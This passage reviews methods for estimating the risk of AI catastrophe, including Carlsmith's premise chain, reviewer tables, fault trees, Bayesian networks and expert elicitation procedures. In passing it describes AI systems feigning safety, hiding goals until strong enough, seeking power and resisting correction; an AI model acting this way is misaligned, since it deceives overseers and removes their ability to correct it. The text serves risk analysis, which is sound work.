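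He found alignment difficulty harder to judge. Developers select AI systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their goals, and a system might pretend to be safer than it is. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and companies have reason to fear liability and regulation.

If alignment proved difficult, he expected some developers to be careless and countries to coordinate badly. But smaller accidents would probably happen first, and people might respond to them. A trillion dollars in damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is also very far from everyone losing control of the world. He therefore gave disempowerment a probability of only 40%, although he thought a world that had already let things go so wrong would be in serious trouble. He said he had not thought much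 about the last premise.

Carlsmith still had to weigh reasons without a common scale. For alignment difficulty, he listed considerations on both sides and arrived at 40%, but he did not show how much each one contributed. Decomposition replaced one judgement with six, each about something narrower and more concrete than "AI risk". That should make them easier to argue about, but another person cannot check how he got from the reasons to 40%, any more than they could if he had estimated the overall risk directly.

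The premises also don't mean exactly the same thing to everyone. "Strong incentives" and "much harder" have no threshold, and Carlsmith warned that the wording was too imprecise for a prediction market. His own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

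One advantage of a list of premises is that an expert can update part of it. AI has advanced a lot since 2021, and many people would now give the timelines premise a probability close to 100%. If nothing else changed, that would raise Carlsmith's original estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. But other numbers probably should change, because there is less time to learn how to control such systems if they arrive sooner.

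### Which premises carry the disagreement

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to give their own probabilities for the same premises, and twelve let it publish their answers. It also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the questions to superforecasters, who answered alone and then discussed the questions as a team. Carlsmith (2023) reports their final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives a selection, in per cent. Reviewers did not have to calculate the overall figure from their other answers.

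| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
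| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

Nate Soares, who grouped the premises differently, gave the highest overall figure, more than 77%. That is almost four million times Thorstad's.

Wallace and the engineer gave the same final answer but disagreed about nearly all the reasoning behind it, which a panel that collected only final answers would have missed. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought they would very probably do great damage if alignment proved difficult. The engineer was almost sure that people could build them, but expected early accidents to prompt corrections before anything worse happened.

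Small differences on each premise also multiply into a large difference in the result. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% give less than 5%. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a gap of more than a hundredfold. Their largest difference on any one premise is a factor of 5, on alignment difficulty, followed by 3.2 on disempowerment, 2.6 on timelines and 1.8 on high-impact failures. The other two premises contribute very little. The gap comes from several ordinary disagreements that all point the same way, though someone who saw only the final figures might attribute it to an extraordinary mistake by one of the two.

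The reviewers with high estimates differed most from those with low ones on two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. These premises account for a factor of 32,000 in the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Thorstad's. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that any loss of control would be permanent. The premise about incentives mattered much less to most reviewers.

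The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, and more optimistic about the later premises. The disempowerment premise contributed most to the gap between their overall estimates, because they gave it 5% and he gave it 40%. They gave 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he gave it 95%. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics and sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it. A panel could pool judgements on the other five premises and let readers judge the last one themselves. Multiplying the answers on those five gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

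The superforecasters' written reasons did not move Carlsmith much. He thought much of the disagreement lay in "how much weight do you give to various considerations", rather than in which considerations were relevant. He added that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in this weighing, even though it is harder to argue about. So the exercise showed where he and the superforecasters disagreed, but not why. Knowing that two people disagree about whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a loss of control is much more useful than knowing that they disagree about AI, but they may still be unable to say why one of them finds this eight times as likely as the other.

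### Do long chains understate the risk?

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many premises leads to estimates that are too low. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith accepts that it could happen in several ways.

One problem is that people fail to take the earlier premises as true when they judge the later ones. Suppose AI developers and governments are equally likely to turn out careless or careful. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if they are careless and a 30% chance if they are careful. Each premise on its own then has a 60% chance of being true, and multiplying the six probabilities gives less than 5%. But the correct probability that all six are true is 27%, because they will probably all be true if developers and governments are careless. An expert who conditioned correctly would treat each true premise as evidence of carelessness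 and give the six premises, in order, 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which few people could work out in their heads.

Reluctance to give very high probabilities has a similar effect. Someone who never goes above 90% would give six premises that are certain to be true a joint probability of 53%, and twelve such premises 28%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He had deliberately kept his answers consistent, though, and did not think the check proved much.

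The superforecasters' answers seem to show the effect. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Part of this gap may come from multiplying medians. For example, if one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%, the median for each premise is 20%, and the medians multiply to 4%. But the first two forecasters' own answers each multiply to 18%.

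A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith notes that someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound even for the kind of disaster he has in mind. He suggests adding a percentage point or two. He leaves out disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the total risk as the probability of disaster by the specified route plus the probability of disaster by any other route, so omitting the second term means assuming that it is zero.

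*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds a second route into its formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, p₂ the probability that it takes over, p₃ the probability that it is then badly aligned, and p₄ the probability that a well-aligned AI cannot be corrected. If p₁ and p₂ are each 50%, p₃ is 30% and p₄ is 20%, the route through bad alignment gives 7.5%, and the route through a well-aligned AI that cannot be corrected adds 3.5%. An expert who considered only bad alignment would miss almost a third of the 11% total risk.

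In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021), a reviewer, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He argued that many things must go right for survival, not for disaster. If six things each have an 80% chance of happening, the risk is 26% when disaster requires all six and 74% when survival does.

Multiplying probabilities can also overstate a risk. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so a 60% chance of failure at each stage gives a risk of 13%. The method overstates the risk if it leaves out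 a way of surviving. Grossi warns of the limits of such "linear" models in a commentary on the paper, *What are the odds?* (2025).

A single overall judgement is no safer. People sometimes give a detailed story a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, as respondents apparently did in the 2022 poll in which extinction through loss of control came out as more likely than extinction from AI in general. Writing out the steps helps to prevent that mistake. It is probably best to ask experts for the probability of each premise, ask for the total separately, and have them explain any difference. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so a panel would want to know which missing routes or misjudged conditions account for the other 21 percentage points.

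### Locating a disagreement between two experts

Carlsmith asked people for their numbers. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, instead tried to work out numbers from what two experts had written. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised the book, disagree on many points. Baum and colleagues placed them in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of events would cause a failure. Their tree needs six things to go wrong before AI causes a global catastrophe, and the dispute bears on three of them:

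- **Containment.** Bostrom thinks an AI system might hide its real goals until it is strong enough to act on them. Goertzel thinks that keeping up such a deception is difficult, so a badly designed system would give itself away while people could still stop it.
- **Goals that people give the AI.** Bostrom thinks human values are so complex that people will probably fail to teach them. Goertzel thinks it is hard but not extraordinarily so, because AI systems are increasingly good at learning complex things.
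- **Goals that the AI gives itself.** Bostrom expects an AI system to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds might converge on similar values, which people might or might not find acceptable.

Baum and colleagues then estimated the chance of failure at each point if Bostrom was right and if Goertzel was right, and how much weight they gave each man's argument.

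| What fails | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People giving the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI giving itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

They assumed that the other three things would certainly go wrong. Bostrom's arguments then give a 51% chance of catastrophe, Goertzel's give 10%, and the weighted combination gives about 25%. Most of the fivefold gap comes from the two points about goals. The dispute about deception, which is probably the most vivid of the three, contributes only a factor of 1.2.

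The figures deserve little confidence. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied them, and both men could be wrong. Baum and colleagues say they made the estimates with little effort, for illustration. They put the two men only ten percentage points apart on deception, which is why it has a small effect. They also set the other three probabilities to 100%, which probably makes all the totals too high.

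The exercise did identify fairly well what Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about. It gives readers three specific questions to investigate, and they can gather evidence on one, such as whether AI systems do give themselves away, without waiting for the others. But the weights in the last two columns are Baum and colleagues' own judgements of how strong each man's argument is. They found Goertzel much more plausible on deception and Bostrom much more plausible on whether an AI would keep its goals. Another reader could reverse both judgements, so the problem of weighing the arguments remains, now in the choice of weights.

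The same measure can affect two branches of the tree. Bostrom has favoured strict confinement of a superintelligence project, while Goertzel thinks that an AI system is safer if it interacts with many people. Confinement makes containment more likely to succeed, but it could deprive the system of contact from which it might learn human values. With Goertzel's figures, the total risk would stay the same if confinement cut the chance of a containment failure from 50% to 40% and raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 50%. Two experts might therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about the size of these effects.

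### Networks of causes

A Bayesian network can include such connections, which a chain or a simple fault tree handles badly. Each claim is a point in a diagram, and an arrow from one claim to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Every claim has a table that gives its probability for each combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. Once someone has filled in the tables, software can work out how any new fact changes the other probabilities.

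*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) uses a drug test as a training example. About 1% of swimmers take a banned drug. The test is positive for 95% of athletes who take it and 2% of those who do not. When Sam, a swimmer, tests positive, the probability that she cheated rises from 1% to 32%. A second positive test raises it to 96%. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can also trigger the test. Honest athletes who take this medicine test positive 10% of the time, so the probability that Sam cheated falls to 49%.

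The medicine matters only because it offers another explanation of the positive results and so reduces the weight of each. It is not itself evidence about whether Sam is honest. Each test multiplied the odds of cheating by 47.5 before the doctor spoke, and by only 9.8 afterwards. A panel that graded the two tests as "strong" and the medicine as "moderate", then added up the grades, could not have represented this interaction. Arguments about AI can interact in the same way.

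BARD is a system that lets a group of people with little training build such a network. They work through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing the variables, drawing the arrows, filling in the probabilities, testing the network on different scenarios, and writing a report. Members use pseudonyms and work alone at each step before seeing one another's attempts. Both practices come from Delphi, an established way of questioning a panel. A facilitator assembles the group's version. Members can enter probabilities as percentages or as phrases with fixed ranges, such as "very likely".

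This process lets members see whether they disagree about what causes what or only about the size of an effect. It includes no rule for resolving disagreements that remain. The facilitator makes the final decision and may combine several members' work or adopt one member's.

### Testing BARD

The US intelligence community's research agency funded BARD, hoping to improve analysts' reasoning. The agency began its own trial but ended it early because too many volunteers dropped out. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a smaller experiment that the developers then ran with paid participants. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software and training in pen-and-paper methods of calculating probabilities.

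Over five weeks, they all worked on three problems. The first was a fairly simple exercise about smoking and cancer. The second involved a fact that, like Sam's medicine, explains away other evidence, and the third involved pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for including the right reasons.

The BARD teams outscored people working alone by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores on the three problems. Even at 1.4 standard deviations, the average team would beat about 92% of individuals if the individuals' scores followed a normal curve. The developers also disguised some reports from each group as reports from the other and found no sign that the format had influenced the markers. Both groups scored low, with teams earning 41% of the available points and individuals 17%, partly because people tend to leave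 out reasons that the marking scheme rewarded. About half of the participants in each group had dropped out by the end.

The problems supplied all the probabilities that people needed, and each had a correct answer. The experiment therefore tested whether people could combine given numbers correctly, the task a network helps with most. For AI catastrophe, experts would have to supply the numbers themselves, and Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about those numbers.

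The experiment also compared teams that had a network with individuals who had none, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from teamwork. An earlier study found that BARD improved the scores of people working alone by 0.8 standard deviations, which suggests that the network helps even without a team. But nobody tested teams that used ordinary software. Such teams might have done quite well, because a group can submit its best member's report. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of five people is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Teams had about five active members, so choosing the best report could in principle explain most of their advantage on the third problem.

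### When the argument itself may be wrong

A network or a chain of premises gives the right answer only if its structure is right. Ord and colleagues offer a way to allow for the possibility that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In the earlier example, the calculated risk, P(X | A), was one in a billion and the chance of a serious mistake was one in a thousand. Suppose the risk given a mistake is also one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

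One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess at how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State began operating, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth. Because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions without destroying stars, they put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times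 the calculated risk.

The wider argument from cosmic rays had a gap that the experts had missed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and calculated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. There would be a danger only if all three arguments failed.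 Three fully independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failure, would all fail only one time in a billion, but arguments that share a physical theory are not fully independent.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt should raise the estimate, because almost any plausible figure for the case where the calculation is wrong will be higher. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that disaster is nearly certain should lower the estimate.

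The correction matters much more for some of Carlsmith's reviewers than for others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the six premises leave out an important route to disaster, or that a reviewer has badly misjudged one of them, and that the risk in that case is 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate of 5% would not change, but Thorstad's would rise from 0.00002% to about 0.05%, some 2,500 times as high, unless he had already allowed for such errors. An expert has to judge this conditional 5% directly rather than calculate it by adding more premises, because it is the risk in whatever circumstances the premises fail to describe.

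## Procedures for questioning a panel

Once a panel has divided a problem into parts, its members still have to put a number on each part, and the way an organiser questions them can change those numbers. Risk analysts have developed set procedures for this questioning, which they call elicitation. Four common ones are Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model. They differ widely in how they treat the reasons behind the numbers, which matters most when experts disagree about how much weight the same arguments deserve.

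The right procedure depends on the panel's aim. Slides from the University of Bristol (2013), which draw on work by Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens, list three aims: a political compromise on a scientific issue, a census of scientists' views, and a rational consensus based on evidence. A census only requires everyone to answer the same question, while a rational consensus also requires a way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

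### Delphi: written reasons without names

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing, makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the estimates and the main reasons for high and low ones, without saying who gave them. Experts whose estimates are far from the rest have to justify them. Everyone then revises their estimate, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle or the planned rounds are complete.

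Anonymity discourages panel members from deferring to the most eminent among them and makes it easier to hold an unpopular view. Experts on catastrophe may need this protection. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could ever happen, and they refused to let him quote them because they thought that even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

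Manheim got useful answers by asking for reasons. He pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, asked what made a disease on this scale impossible, and had the specialists describe what such a disease would have to be like. They then agreed reasonably well. One still called it impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always be enough to prevent it, which other people could examine.

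Delphi also has experts share their reasons, but the summary shows them each other's numbers too. Someone who moves towards the middle may have found an argument convincing, or may just want to avoid standing out. According to *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), outliers also have more work to do, which some critics see as a punishment. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the arguments resolved the experts' disagreement.

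Rowe and Beard mention a Delphi study of hepatitis C in which experts' estimates of the chances of dying, or of moving from one stage of the disease to another, stayed too far apart for a consensus. They think such a result would be valuable in research on existential risk, where people often overstate their confidence.

### IDEA: discuss, then answer alone

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and its standard manual is *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017). Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss the differences, in a meeting or online. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private answer, and the facilitator combines these second answers without requiring the experts to reach a consensus.

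Direct discussion suits the layered arguments that Gowers described. If one expert has never heard the usual reply to an objection, another can supply it and then hear the rejoinder. The same exchange might take several rounds if the experts communicated only through written summaries. However, IDEA has no step for recording which argument changed whose mind, so an outsider who sees two estimates move closer together can't tell why.

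In IDEA, experts give four answers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence, but their ranges are not comparable until someone rescales them to the same level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 attacks a year, with a range of 5 to 20 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 2.5 to 25.

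This works badly for very unlikely events. If the best guess is a 2% risk and the 60% range is 0.5% to 10%, stretching it the same way puts the lower end below zero. The same calculation in log-odds gives a range of about 0.25% to 21%. A more basic problem is that nobody will ever observe a true value for the probability of a catastrophe by 2050, whereas a count of attacks has a true value that a range can either contain or miss. For single events, users of IDEA often drop the fourth part of the question and ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates.

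### SHELF: what an impartial observer would believe

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). According to its website, even an untrained facilitator should be able to run it competently by following the documentation.

Each expert first judges the quantity privately. In one version, the expert names a value that the true answer is equally likely to be above or below, then divides each half in the same way. In another, the expert spreads chips over a row of boxes to show how likely each range of values is. The facilitator turns these answers into curves, shows them to the group and leads a discussion.

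The group then has to agree on a single distribution, though its members don't have to hold the same beliefs. O'Hagan (2023) explains in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* that the group adopts the point of view of a rational impartial observer, an imaginary person who has seen everyone's judgements, heard the whole discussion, and would probably give some weight to each expert's opinion.

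This gives arguments a larger role than they have in Delphi or IDEA, because the group must decide together how far each argument should move a listener's estimate. It also lets experts concede something to an argument without abandoning their own view. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1% might accept that a fair-minded listener would end up at 1%.

But the experts may disagree about what the observer would conclude, just as they disagree about the risk. Someone who finds the case for catastrophe weak will probably expect a rational person to find it weak too. If permissivists are right, several rational, impartial observers could also hear the same discussion and reach different conclusions. The group would then have to choose between them, and a confident speaker or the facilitator could easily influence the choice.

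### Cooke's classical model: weights from test questions

In the classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, an expert's influence depends on their answers to test questions, not on their reasons. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

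If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart at least this far from that pattern. Here are the scores of two invented experts after 20 questions:

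| | Below lowest | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pattern | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Clara | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| David | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

David's ranges missed half of the true answers, when they should have missed about one in ten. Experts also get an information score, which is higher if their ranges are narrow. Without it, someone could do fairly well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The two scores are then multiplied:

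weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Without a cut-off, David would still have little influence, because Clara would have about 1,500 times his weight even if his information score were three times hers. Performance weighting can also be added to other procedures, and Hemming has shown how to use it with IDEA.

A fair test of whether the model's weights improve on equal weights needs separate questions for setting the weights and scoring the panels, because using the same questions for both favours the weighted panels. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights with some of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good,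 a result this lopsided would happen less than once in a thousand times. Cooke was testing his own method, but the procedure is fair, and the result is good evidence that the weights help on questions similar to the test questions.

### The ice sheets

One of the best-known uses of the classical model concerns a slow, partly unprecedented danger. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), questioned 22 specialists about the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets. For each ice sheet, they asked how snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would change by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 under two levels of warming. The weighted panel gave these estimates of how much the three ice sheets together would add to sea level by 2100:

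| Warming | Median estimate | Value with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

After adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of other glaciers, Bamber and colleagues concluded that, with 5°C of warming, a total sea-level rise of more than two metres by 2100 was within the range planners should consider. The median alone would not have shown that a rise this large was plausible.

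The weights did not always matter much. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that, for 2050 with strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weighted one. Lorenz and Fritz later repeated the exercise with language models.

In an earlier study, Bamber and Willy Aspinall tested how stable experts' judgements were by asking them the same questions again two years later, without letting them consult their first answers. An organiser could give more weight to experts whose answers stay the same. But as Beard and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether an expert changed an answer because the first one had little basis or because the expert had learned something.

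### Does skill on test questions carry over?

Colson and Cooke showed that skill carries over from one set of questions to another in the same field when all the questions have known answers. The ice-sheet study depended on skill also carrying over from present measurements to distant dates. That is plausible for 2100, because scientists can already observe many of the relevant processes, but less plausible for 2300.

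The organiser of a panel on AI catastrophe could test members on AI milestones due in the next year or two, but would need skill on those questions to carry over to much longer-range ones. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out how success on the two kinds of question is related, and Rowe and Beard doubt that the correlation is necessarily positive. Superforecasters' advantage also shrank considerably on questions about events more than 12 months ahead.

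An expert whose ranges are too narrow on 20 questions about computing will probably also be overconfident about AI catastrophe, so the organiser could use the test to warn or train such experts. But the test can't show who is right about how strongly an argument supports a forecast of catastrophe. If an optimist and a pessimist score equally well, the classical model gives them equal weight and their disagreement remains.

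### Nine experts on AI and ransomware

A large recent use of IDEA for AI risk comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers used a human panel for one of these, in which criminals lock or steal a smaller company's data and demand a ransom. That model divides the risk into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.

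Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. Each estimated ten parts of the model at five levels of AI ability, with each level defined by the hardest test task an AI system could do. For example, they estimated how many criminal groups would attempt the modelled attacks at each level. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

The process was a heavy burden on the experts, who each made 50 estimates per round. Every estimate included a best guess, a range, a confidence level and written reasons, so each expert gave 400 numbers over two rounds. The organisers had already reduced the load by leaving out any stage at which attackers would succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), says a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people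 who understand both AI and the risk in question.

The experts' estimates implied that more capable AI would increase the total risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This difference may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

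Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as they might if they treated disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation for individual experts varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some answers appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure only a third of the level without AI, seemingly because they had overlooked that baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

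The record of the discussion is perhaps more useful than the numbers. The experts discussed whether AI would bring in new attackers. Some argued that the main barrier isn't technical, because established ransomware gangs vet new partners and may demand a deposit. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available code. A further reply was that victims pay only if they believe the threat, so a gang needs a reputation. The record includes arguments on both sides and the replies to them, but nobody graded them, so readers can't tell how much each one affected the estimates.

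The discussion also showed that one question was too broad because it covered two ways attackers can spread once inside a network. Only a very capable AI would help them exploit software flaws, but a weaker one might help them deceive staff. Experts had to average over both, and their answers varied widely.

The companion paper describes a simple way to check whether an expert is examining the arguments. The researchers prepared 12 probabilities with reasons for each, then falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons before sending the set to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. Only one reviewer took this test, but any panel could easily repeat it.

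For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used estimates from language models. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk. The two decreases, for espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, were partly an artefact, because the language models gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The study is a good example of how to question experts about AI, but it does not estimate the risk of catastrophe. It measures average yearly economic damage, and Murray and colleagues say that rare, extreme events need a separate model.

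### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three or four months. A 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tried replacing everyone in a Delphi study, including the facilitator, with language models. Five copies of one model play different experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. They give estimates and reasons, read a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own.

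To compare such estimates with known values, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents find or exploit flaws in software. They hid one agent's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

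The panels were relying on what they knew about the agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. The panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel could see. Estimating one score from similar ones is also far easier than estimating the risk of an event with no precedent.

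They then compared the panels with human experts. In an earlier study of how much AI would help criminals develop malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5 points. The language models were further from the experts on the ice sheets. For 2050 with strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, against 120 mm from the experts, and for 2300 the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The models might also have seen the original ice-sheet study in their training data.

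In the ransomware study, the written reasons helped to explain why the language models gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but most of the simulated panellists had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Testing questions on a language model first to find ambiguities like this one could save a human panel a good deal of time.

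Simulated experts do not supply the independent judgements a panel needs. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists had read the summary, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. Five personas on one model therefore provide little more than that model's opinion, and their close agreement after discussion is almost no evidence that it is right. Different models provide more variety, but they too learn from much of the same text, including experts' published estimates of AI risk.

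Human experts in that study also moved towards one another, with a measure of the spread of their answers falling from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the experts moved towards the panel's average without mentioning it in their reasons, whereas the language models often cited it. So experts' written reasons for changing their minds may leave out the influence of other people's answers.

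### How practice has changed since 2018

In an earlier review, Rowe and Beard observed that people give probabilities of catastrophe for different purposes, such as to predict, to set priorities, or to get different groups to work together. An estimate made for one purpose can mislead people who use it for another. Martin Hellman, for example, deliberately understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take his figure seriously. Rowe and Beard recommended procedures such as Delphi, which researchers had hardly used for existential risk, and asked authors to state the purpose of their estimates.

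Beard and colleagues then examined 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, the estimates relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. Two estimates of the risk that research on altered viruses would cause a pandemic used the same simple, explicit model, yet differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

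One evaluation rated methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and found that none was best overall. Methods that improve experts' judgements through training or discussion, including Delphi and IDEA, did fairly well on rigour but poorly on ease of use. Methods that weight experts by past performance did worse on rigour, mainly because nobody can test experts on unprecedented events. The evaluation reported that no one had yet used Delphi to put a number on an existential risk.

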